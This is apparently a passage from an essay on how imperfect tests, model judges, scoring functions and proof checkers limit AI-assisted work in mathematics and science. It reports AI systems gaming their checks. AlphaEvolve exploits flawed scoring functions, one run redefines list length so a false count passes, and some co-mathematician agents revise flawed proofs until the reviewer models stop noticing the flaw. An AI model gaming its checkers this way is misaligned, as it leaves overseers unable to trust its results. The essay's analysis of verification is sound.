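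Weaker models had more of these failures among their accepted programs. For many of them, a program that passed the ordinary tests was still less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Better tests could close that gap, but no amount of resampling could.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that later tries are less trustworthy than earlier ones, which the simple formula does not predict. The reason is that problems differ in difficulty. They model this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B:

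- 58 per cent of tasks are easy, and the model gets these right 87 per cent of the time;
- 42 per cent are hard, and it gets these right 13 per cent of the time;
- the tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

A rejected program is evidence that the task is hard. The probability that it is hard rises from 42 to 83 per cent after one rejection, and to 97 per cent after two. A program accepted on the first try is therefore right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent on the second try and 42 per cent on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third try does more harm than good on average, even if computing is free. In experiments with four models, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for every model.

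Differences in difficulty also make the first formula too optimistic. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27 per cent of the time on average, so ten independent tries should succeed on 96 per cent of problems. Iyengar found that the real figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, would have raised the figure by 5 percentage points if the two had failed independently, but it added 1.6 because they mostly failed on the same problems.

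Iyengar found that 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the HumanEval tests, compared with 31 per cent of GPT-4o's. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' results, despite appearing to contradict them, because a strong model makes few mistakes and those few tend to be near misses. Suppose a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and a strong one 90 per cent, with those false positive rates. Then 88 per cent of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97 per cent of the strong model's. But a team can't assume that the false positive rate it measured for its tests with an old model will hold for a new one.

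### Models that check models

Where no test exists, a second model can act as the verifier. Whether it is good enough depends on how often the first model is right. *AgentSynth* (2025) reports an experiment that altered successful runs of a computer-use agent so that they narrowly missed their goal, for example by saving a file under an almost correct name. A language model accepted 12 per cent of these near misses. If it accepted all wrong answers at that rate, 89 per cent of accepted attempts would be right when half of all attempts were right, but only 8 per cent would be when one attempt in a hundred was right.

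*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks. It measured a verifier's gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having them checked by a model from a different family. A stronger model was also more likely to accept a wrong answer if that model or a closely related one had written it.

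Part of the explanation may be that the newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second round of the same checking would add little. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions but only 1 or 2 per cent of Llama 3's. Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in other subjects.

Asking several models to judge an answer helps only if they make different mistakes. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) recommends it for long solutions to difficult mathematics problems, where a single judge struggles. On the competition problems in MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers that Iyengar examined were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93 to 96 per cent and of wrong answers from 51 to 53 per cent, so it didn't help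 overall. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and using nine verdicts instead of one raised the final score by 4.8 points when the system had 64 candidates to choose from.

A verifier trained for the job can do better. *Critique to Verify* (2025) describes one with only 1.5 billion parameters that beat majority voting on five mathematics benchmarks. But the advantage may not carry over to other subjects. Iyengar also tested a combined score from several learned verifiers. It picked right answers for 86 to 93 per cent of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81 per cent for the judges. On GPQA, it picked right answers for about 43 per cent, which was worse than asking one judge once.

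### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a general rule about which tasks AI will master. He begins with the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes many trials to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, though, takes about as long as adding them. Someone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

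Wei's law holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. For him, a task is easy to verify to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- the verifier can check many solutions at once;
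- its verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution;
- it can rank solutions by how good they are.

The law is about training, in which verdicts change the model. In a combined system, verdicts may only be used to select among the model's answers. Both uses need many accurate verdicts that are easy to obtain, so the first four conditions apply to both. Ranking matters most when right answers are rare. If each try succeeds with probability p, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes about 3/p tries, or three billion when p is one in a billion. Scores can guide the next try by showing which wrong answers are closer, which a pass-or-fail verdict cannot do. Guessing a long encryption key is possible in principle and each guess is very easy to check, but a wrong guess reveals nothing about how close it was. It is hard to see how easy checking alone would let AI find the key.

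As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, and we can't tell how much easy checking contributed to AI's success. *benchmarking real work* similarly argues that tests of how long a task AI can complete contain too few "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to evaluate, and that long software projects contain more of them.

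People can often make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Wei's examples are an answer key for a competition problem and a good set of tests for a program. *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests that an agent without tests could write some from its instructions and then search for a program that passes them. Those tests would only be as reliable as the agent's reading of the instructions.

### Is checking easier than generating?

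John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the usual intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased selection of problems. Computer scientists widely believe that P ≠ NP, where P is roughly the class of problems a computer can solve quickly and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. So they believe that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, which Wentworth calls a much less impressive claim.

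His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops running, or halts. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

One commenter replied that the intuition comes from everyday life rather than from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. The halting example also depends on borderline cases. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one whose behaviour is unclear.

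Wentworth answered that sending work back is less promising if whoever produced it is looking for cases that will fool the checker. He also thought the everyday examples were easy only because nobody expects the checker to catch everything. He wrote that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error meant a death sentence. The commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write one either. Wentworth's better example is secure software, because a single vulnerability makes the claim of security false.

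The commenter conceded that showing software to be secure is hard, but said that a specific vulnerability is easy to confirm once someone has found it, if necessary by carrying out the attack. People could then use one AI system to find faults in another's work. The best evidence offered that faults are easy to confirm once found is the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. According to the commenter, laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone points them out. Another participant objected that repeatedly finding and fixing faults never shows that none remain. Wentworth added that people would mostly miss faults that were too hard to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare.

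Another reply was that whoever produces an answer should also have to supply a proof. In one commenter's example of hard checking, multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that a given number is the product of exactly two primes generally requires factoring it. If the two primes come with the number as proof, the check is quick. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, also supports the common intuition in one area, with a formal result that finding true statements about programs is harder than checking proposed ones.

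Wentworth is right that checking is not easier for every problem. But the replies matter more for combined systems, because the builder can often choose what form an answer must take. For example, many websites have users write in a simpler format than HTML, because it is hard to confirm that a piece of HTML is harmless. Requiring a form that is easy to check means that fewer answers qualify. A model that produces a right answer 10 per cent of the time may produce one with a checkable proof only 1 per cent of the time, or never.

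### Kinds of hard checking

A task can be hard to check for several reasons. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fully verifiable tasks, where the input determines the answer, from "ideally verifiable" ones, where some missing context would settle it. The rest are unverifiable, because people may disagree even with all the context. *benchmarking real work* instead separates tasks with an unclear goal from those with a clear goal where it is hard to confirm the goal was met. Hard-to-check tasks can be usefully divided further by what might help with checking them.

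| Why checking is hard | Example | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People disagree about what is good | Making a game more fun | A narrower goal, or a trial with players |
| The answer comes without evidence | A number said to be the product of two primes | Requiring the factors, or a proof |
| Checking takes a lot of work | Confirming every statement in an essay | A source for each statement, and spot checks |
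| The result arrives late | A new diet | An early indicator, if a reliable one exists |
| One hidden fault is enough to fail | Secure software | A restricted format, or a formal proof |

Cheaper labour or better models can make it practical to check every statement in an essay, but they don't make a diet's effects appear sooner or settle what "fun" means. Some tasks combine several of these problems. A company's ten-year plan, for example, may have a disputed goal and a result that arrives too late to help choose between plans.

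### How errors build up over many steps

Most projects depend on many right answers in a row. If each of n steps is right with probability q, the errors are independent and a single error ruins the result, the whole chain succeeds with probability

q^n

If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes 100 steps without error 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. Suppose a verifier checks each step as it is made, accepts every right one, and has the model retry the steps it rejects. If q is the chance that the model gets a step right and f is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one, each accepted step is right with probability q / (q + f(1 − q)). The chance of a fully correct chain is then as follows.

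| Steps | No checking | Verifier accepts 10% of errors | Verifier accepts 1% of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36% | 90% |

A verifier that catches nine errors in ten allows a chain of steps about ten times as long at the same reliability. This verifier can be much weaker than the one the earlier example required, because the model gets most steps right.

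The timing of the check also matters. With a perfect check only at the end of a 1,000-step chain, a system would go through about 23,000 complete attempts, or 23 million steps, before producing a good one. A perfect check after every step would reduce the total to about 1,010 steps. These figures assume that later steps never repair earlier errors. Software agents often do repair them, so q^n underestimates their chance of success.

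*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step checking on an extreme case. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The system used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a strategy that works for any even number of disks.

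The check was a vote. For each move, the system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and its errors all go to one rival answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, a lead of three votes gives a 34 per cent chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives 99 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains remain practical. GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than this, and with a lead of three the system made every move correctly.

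Correlated errors were the main danger. Meyerson and colleagues found that a very long or badly formatted response was a sign of faulty reasoning, so the system discarded such responses before counting votes. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

A vote can replace a verifier here because the model nearly always gets the next move right. On the MATH problems, the most common answer was often wrong, so Llama's majority vote stalled at around 41 per cent and more votes didn't help. The puzzle also came divided into steps, with a strategy that guaranteed success if the model followed it. An ordinary program can solve it too. The experiment therefore shows that unreliable parts can carry out a very long plan, but it is not evidence that they could have made the plan.

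### When every part passes and the whole fails

In the puzzle, a million correct moves add up to a correct solution. Other projects can fail even when every part passes its own test, and the simplest reason is that the parts don't fit together. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gives the example of two agents writing different functions of the same program. One function stores its records as a list, while the other expects a dictionary keyed by ID. Each function may work with its own kind of data, but the two fail when combined.

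Chacón Sartori tested this with Claude Sonnet 4 on 51 small programming tasks. One agent working alone passed 89 per cent of the tests when it had a full description of each function, and 56 per cent when it had only the functions' names and inputs. Two agents that divided the functions between them passed 58 per cent with the full descriptions and 25 per cent without them. The experiment deliberately made clashes likely by telling one agent to prefer lists and the other dictionaries, and by hiding the code that set up the shared data. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how often agents clash in normal use. The repair results are more informative, and show that a third agent brought the score back to 89 per cent when it received both halves and the full description. Without the description, adding a list of detected conflicts made no difference.

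Tests of individual parts can miss such clashes because programmers often replace the neighbouring parts with mocks, which are stand-ins that return prepared responses. *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (2026) points out that such a test never exercises the real interaction. A mock also has to behave like the part it replaces, and the test has to check the right things. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examined tests written by coding agents and focused on those that ran properly but were faulty. In more than 44 per cent of these failures, the test left out a check it should have made.

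Strict interfaces can solve much of this problem. In Dezyne, a language for designing software components, each interface has a contract that defines how the components on either side must behave. *Dezyne* (2021) explains that proving every component correct against its contracts also proves the complete system correct. But someone has to write contracts that cover everything that matters between the components. According to *Re:Form* (2025), functions that call one another need specifications that account for constraints on the whole program, beyond what each function needs by itself.

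A requirement that nobody wrote down is harder to deal with, because a test derived from the written requirements will usually omit it too. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) examined tests that agents wrote from requirements. For each of the five agent set-ups, missing information in the requirement accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the cases in which a test passed but missed faults it should have caught. In one group, the requirements listed only a few fields of a program's response, but the reference test compared the whole response. Only 9 of the agents' 320 passing tests caught every fault.

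*Good Benchmarks* (2026) offers a rough way to find such gaps before the work begins. Two experts each write a verifier from the task description. If the description is complete, any solution that passes one verifier should pass the other. A solution that passes only one points to something the description left open. This method takes two experts' time, and it won't reveal an assumption they both made without noticing.

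Agreement on how to check a task also doesn't show that the task was the right one. GPT-5-mini, for example, wrote gardening subtasks for a question about deception. Two experts would probably have agreed on how to check those subtasks, but the answers could not have settled the question. Someone had to compare the subtasks with the original question to catch the mistake. If the goal is wrong from the start, only someone who knows what the result is for can catch it.

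## Mathematics and algorithm design, where checking is cheap

The solution to many open problems in mathematics is an object that is hard to find but easy to check by calculation, such as a set of numbers with a stated property. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on such problems by having language models rewrite computer programs over many rounds. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 problems, most of which involve finding a better bound on some quantity.

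One of them concerns difference bases. A difference basis for the numbers 1 to n is a set of whole numbers in which every number from 1 to n is the difference of two members. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} works for 1 to 6, since 1 = 1 − 0, 2 = 6 − 4, 3 = 4 − 1, 4 = 4 − 0, 5 = 6 − 1 and 6 = 6 − 0. The aim is to cover a long range with few numbers. Mathematicians score a set by squaring its size and dividing by n, so lower is better. The example scores 16/6, or about 2.667. Before AlphaEvolve, the record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers 1 to 6,166. A proof rules out any score below about 2.434.

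To check the record, a program only has to calculate 8,128 differences. A run of AlphaEvolve on such a problem goes roughly as follows.

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring function. Here the function would confirm that the differences cover every number from 1 to n, then calculate the score.
2. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, with any advice the person has given, and a language model writes changed versions.
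3. The scoring function, which AlphaEvolve cannot edit, runs each new program and scores the result.
4. The higher-scoring programs become the starting material for the next round.

In most of the searches for constructions, the evolving program was itself a search procedure and did not write down an answer directly. It had a fixed time (100 seconds, say) to improve on the best construction so far. One slow, compute-intensive call to a language model could then start a search through millions of candidates that used little compute for each.

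AlphaEvolve could not beat 2.6571 without expert advice. Georgiev and colleagues then gave it working code for Singer difference sets, a known algebraic construction, and it reached 2.6390, closing about 8 per cent of the gap between the old record and the proven limit. Because the same system tried the problem with and without the human contribution, this is good evidence that the combination did better than the machine alone. AlphaEvolve may not have been necessary, though, because a mathematician with the same code and an ordinary search program might also have beaten the record.

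In another experiment, AlphaEvolve needed a much smaller hint. It was searching for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite plane that satisfy a condition on lines. It stopped improving while its sets were still much larger than the best known construction. When Georgiev and colleagues told it only what size was possible, its results improved immediately and eventually matched that size.

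On the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. In 11 dimensions, for example, it raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one from 592 to 593. It always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that it was good at finding constructions already within reach of standard ideas, but probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new idea.

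*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of open-source systems. The models most often adjusted a program's numerical settings, although changes to its structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30 per cent of the lines added during a run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. These results suggest that the systems select good programs effectively, but search with little planning and often repeat earlier attempts.

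### How a search exploits its scorer

If a flaw in the scoring function is easier to exploit than the problem is to solve, a long search will probably find the flaw. This happened on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted, which asks for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. Their scoring function estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which is accurate for smooth functions but can be badly wrong for jagged ones. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing very jagged functions with impossibly high scores.

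Selection alone can amplify scoring errors, without any intention to cheat. Suppose the scorer slightly overestimates one function. The program that produced it ranks slightly too high, so it survives into the next round. Some of its new versions increase the error, and they survive too. A false positive rate measured on ordinary wrong answers therefore understates the danger, because each round of selection makes the wrong answers that the scorer overrates more common. On related problems, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only functions made of flat steps of equal width, for which a program can calculate the overlap exactly.

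The flaw can also be in the code around the mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user whose run redefined what "length" meant for a list. A scorer that uses the list's length to count the items in an answer would then accept a false count.

Overfitting is a milder version of the same problem. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs evolved on the public tests of programming contests and rescored them on the hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

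One safeguard is to check the final result with a slow, trusted checker. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used AlphaEvolve to study MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Earlier work had proved that guaranteeing 98.83 per cent of the best possible result is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists expect no fast method to exist. The proof depended on a gadget, a small network that translates pieces of one hard problem into pieces of another. AlphaEvolve found a better gadget with 19 nodes, which lowered the figure to 98.7 per cent.

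People had already proved that any better gadget gives a better theorem, so only the gadget needed checking. That check was slow until AlphaEvolve wrote a version 10,000 times faster. The search used the fast checker, but Nagda and colleagues ran the original brute-force checker on the final gadgets, so a bug in the fast one could have wasted computing time but not produced a false theorem.

### What AlphaEvolve's users supplied

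Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but they knew the system well by then. Bäuerle and colleagues gave it to 11 mathematicians from outside the company for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 each, and have published several papers based on them. They usually ran more than one experiment on a problem, typically starting with short runs, each correcting something in the one before, and ending with runs that lasted days.

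Many corrections dealt with constraints that nobody had thought to write down. Mathematicians usually knew what they wanted to maximise, but they noticed some requirements only when a run violated them. They also had to learn which formulations suited AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's experts had spent many months on this and discovered, for example, that asking for a program that searched for an arrangement of spheres worked better than asking for the arrangement directly.

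Scoring functions could be correct and still need changes. One user wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. A score that only counted hyperplanes didn't show AlphaEvolve whether a six-cut solution was close to a five-cut one. The user and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit to five cuts that slice most of the edges, with a high penalty for each edge missed. The user warned that slicing 99 per cent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them, so too much partial credit could lead the search to the wrong kind of answer.

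The mathematicians' third job was to interpret the output. A run could produce tens of thousands of programs, often more than 1,000 lines long, so they mostly looked at pictures and at the constructions. They had to decide whether a better score came from an error, luck or an idea worth using elsewhere. Sometimes the idea was more useful than the construction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built Nikodym sets from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. Georgiev and colleagues simplified the approach by hand and obtained a better construction, which beat the previous record.

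Bäuerle and colleagues describe what people did, but not how much worse the results would have been without them, because they ran no experiment without a mathematician. Software was already taking over some of the work. One model drafted the starting program and scoring function from a plain description, and another checked for known loopholes before a run began, though users still found new ones afterwards.

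### What a proof checker guarantees

A scoring function can check one construction, but a theorem about every number or every network needs a proof. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small program, confirms that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true unless the kernel or the axioms are faulty. This holds whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came before it.

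The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (the whole numbers from 0 upwards). If the writer overlooks this, the statement may be easy to prove for a reason unrelated to the intended problem.

The invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic's model Claude settled in December 2026, shows how much exact wording matters. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that any complex linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space has an eigenvector, and that the transformation maps the line through that vector into itself. The problem is whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where vectors have lengths and angles. Specifically, it is whether every bounded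 operator (one that stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor) maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude's counterexample proves that the answer is no.

If the formal statement had said "Banach space", a broader class in which vectors have lengths but need not have angles, Lean could have accepted a correct proof of a result that was already known. Per Enflo and Charles Read published counterexamples for Banach spaces in the 1980s. Leaving out the word "closed" would have made the statement false, because applying any operator repeatedly to one vector generates a subspace that the operator maps into itself. In an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, this subspace is never the whole space unless its limits are included.

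Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) checked for both mistakes. It traced every term in the formal statement back to its definition and confirmed that the theorem covers closed subspaces of Hilbert spaces. When the auditors deleted the condition that the subspace be closed, Lean rejected the proof, as it should. They also ran the original proof through three separate checkers and found only Lean's three standard axioms and no "sorry", the placeholder that lets Lean accept an unproved step.

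Writing the formal version of a proof used to take a great deal of work. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which seven participants each translated six proofs into Lean, three with AI tools and three without. The tools raised the chance of getting both statement and proof right by 30 percentage points (95% interval: 10 to 50). Most participants kept control of the strategy and used AI for smaller tasks. The tools predate the coding agents that now do much of this work.

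AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained to write Lean proofs, was an early attempt to automate proving. In 2024, it and a geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into Lean. The following year, Gemini Deep Think, a system built on a general language model, reached the gold-medal standard.

Georgiev and colleagues later chained three of these systems together. AlphaEvolve found a construction for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. Few results in mathematics come closer to specialised systems achieving together what none did alone. However, people passed the work from one system to the next, and the full chain succeeded only because the proof was fairly elementary. In four dimensions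 the proof involved elliptic curves, which were too difficult for AlphaProof, so people had to check it by hand.

### A division of labour in May 2026

The scaffold described in *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) automates much of that coordination. A mathematician discusses a question with a coordinating agent and approves a set of goals. The coordinator hands each goal to other agents, which search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Reviewer agents must approve a report before the system marks it as finished. If the agents get stuck, the coordinator asks the mathematician for help.

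The mathematician Marc Lackenby used it on a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory. A presentation describes a group by a list of generators and relations between them. The problem is whether every finite group has a finite presentation in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite.

1. Lackenby typed in the problem, and the system set one group of agents to prove the statement and another to disprove it.
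2. A computer search found two presentations without the property. This did not settle the question, since the same groups could have other presentations with it.
3. A reviewer agent noticed a method that might prove the statement true, and the agents wrote it up.
4. A reviewer found a gap, so the system marked the proof as incorrect.
5. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy very clever and realised that he knew how to fill the gap.
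6. The agents wrote out the complete proof. Lackenby generalised it and added examples, and a last review found two minor issues, which he fixed.

The agents supplied most of the plan, and Lackenby made the decisive correction. A system that discarded rejected answers would have lost this one. Lackenby thought the system worked best for someone who knew the area, and some other early users found it less useful.

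Zheng and colleagues also tested the scaffold without a mathematician on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with definite answers. The scaffold solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent), compared with 19 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was built on. The scaffold clearly helped, but its models could generate unlimited text, so some of the gain may come from extra computing. Newer models have far exceeded both scores.

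Language models reviewed the co-mathematician's proofs, which were written in ordinary mathematical language. Occasionally, an agent that could not repair a flawed proof kept revising it until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw. This is much like AlphaEvolve exploiting a scoring function, and the revised proof can have a flaw that people also find hard to spot. Requiring a formal proof would prevent this, provided the formal statement matched the intended theorem.

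### The human share by December 2026

By the end of 2026, models were finding the main ideas in results much more important than a better difference basis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) calls the leading systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. He writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of these problems within a few months. People's contributions varied widely between cases.

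| Result | Source of the main idea | What people did | Final check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference bases, 2025 | A known construction, improved by AlphaEvolve | Set up the search and supplied code for the construction | A calculation |
| Kourovka problem, May 2026 | The co-mathematician's agents | Chose the problem, filled a gap and generalised the result | Lackenby and reviewer agents |
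| Minimum spanning trees, November 2026 | A language model | Verified, simplified and clarified the proof | The three human authors |
| A Cohen–Lenstra prediction, December 2026 | A team of agents | Guided the agents | Lean |
| Invariant subspaces, December 2026 | A language model | Confirmed the argument and improved its presentation | Lean |

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic algorithm that finds one in linear time, meaning that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The problem had been open for decades. AI generated the main ideas, and the three researchers verified and simplified them, which almost reversed the usual roles in a combined system, where people supply the strategy and the machine does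 the checking. Checking was not especially easy here, because running the algorithm on examples cannot establish that it is fast on every network, so the three had to verify a proof.

The Cohen–Lenstra result concerns number systems called imaginary quadratic fields, in which numbers may factor into primes in more than one way. Each field has a class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, for every odd prime p, the number of elements in the class group whose pth power is the identity averages 2 across these fields. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved this for 3 in 1971, but for 5 nobody could prove even that the average was bounded. Google DeepMind's agent system Cogentic proved that the average for 5 is also 2.

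Cogentic ran on an internal version of Gemini 4. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic produced both the initial discovery and the later advances under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, who also used a second agent system, Aletheia 2. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that Pagano was the only human collaborator and that Cogentic wrote the main theorems and their proofs in Lean. "Guidance" could mean anything from naming the problem to suggesting the key strategy. Pagano may have mainly chosen the problem and left nearly everything else to the agents, or he may have supplied much of the planning by repeatedly turning them away from dead ends.

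Cogentic's agents all ran on a broadly capable model, so either way the result shows what organising agents can get out of such a model, not that narrow systems can add up to a general one. The invariant subspace result gives even less support to the idea that a person must supply the agency. An internal Claude model found the counterexample, and Go Check Yourself lists the human contribution as reading, confirming and improving the presentation. The model and Lean still form a combined system, but Lean only does the checking, while the model did the planning and probably most of the correcting.

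That pattern had begun to appear several months earlier. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n. The model constructed sets in which the number of such pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. Mathematicians then checked the argument and worked out how to present it.

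All these problems were already well known, and generations of mathematicians had chosen them as worth solving. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and make sense of the results. The cases here are consistent with people setting the agenda and interpreting the results, but the claim about first strategies looks doubtful for invariant subspaces and minimum spanning trees. Moradifam argues that people will continue to decide which questions matter, because that depends on taste and on the culture of the field. Solving famous problems cannot test this claim. A better test would be whether mathematicians take up questions that a model has generated without being given a list of problems.

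Making sense of the results has become a larger part of the work. In January 2026 a language model and the theorem-proving system Aristotle together produced a Lean proof of another Erdős problem, and a mathematician then translated it into ordinary mathematical prose. Cătălin Badea has written a similar explanation of Claude's counterexample, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs. A simpler proof helps people see why the theorem is true and use its ideas on other problems, although it doesn't make the theorem more certain once Lean has accepted the original proof. Lean cannot check whether an explanation helps people in these ways.

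## Laboratory science, where checking is slow

A biologist who wants to know whether a newly designed protein binds to its target has to wait weeks while a laboratory makes and tests it. Lean, by contrast, can check many proofs in seconds, and a model whose proof fails can try again at once. Models can now propose hypotheses and molecules much faster than laboratories can test them, so the speed of researchers and models working together often depends on how long the tests take.

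*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) divides AI-assisted research into five steps, which for a new protein would go roughly as follows.

1. A model proposes a protein that might bind to the target.
2. Someone works out what an experiment should show if the proposal is right.
3. People or robots make the protein and run the experiment.
4. The result changes what the researchers or the model believe, and they choose the next proposal.
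5. They state a conclusion no stronger than the evidence supports. A binding test can show that the protein binds under the conditions of the test, but not that it would treat a disease.

The next table shows how many times a year this loop could run if each round had to wait for the previous one to finish. It assumes ten seconds for a proof check and three weeks for a binding test. The other durations come from cases described below.

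| Check | Time for a result | Rounds in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | 10 seconds | About 3 million |
| Routine chemical analysis | 4 days | 91 |
| Protein binding test | 3 weeks | 17 |
| Phase 3 drug trial | At least 52 weeks | 1 at most |

A laboratory can partly make up for slow checking by testing hundreds of candidates at once, but researchers have to choose the whole batch before they see any of its results. AlphaEvolve's long chains of small improvements would be impossible at 17 rounds a year.

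### A search through 1.9 billion protein clusters

In September 2026 Anthropic announced its new biology laboratory's first result, the discovery of an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's scientists asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They worked without human input for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions and filed 19 reports for people to review.

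The discovery came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted how often it occurred and checked whether known systems or published papers contained anything similar. The repeats resemble a CRISPR array, the stretch of bacterial DNA whose discovery eventually led to a gene-editing tool.

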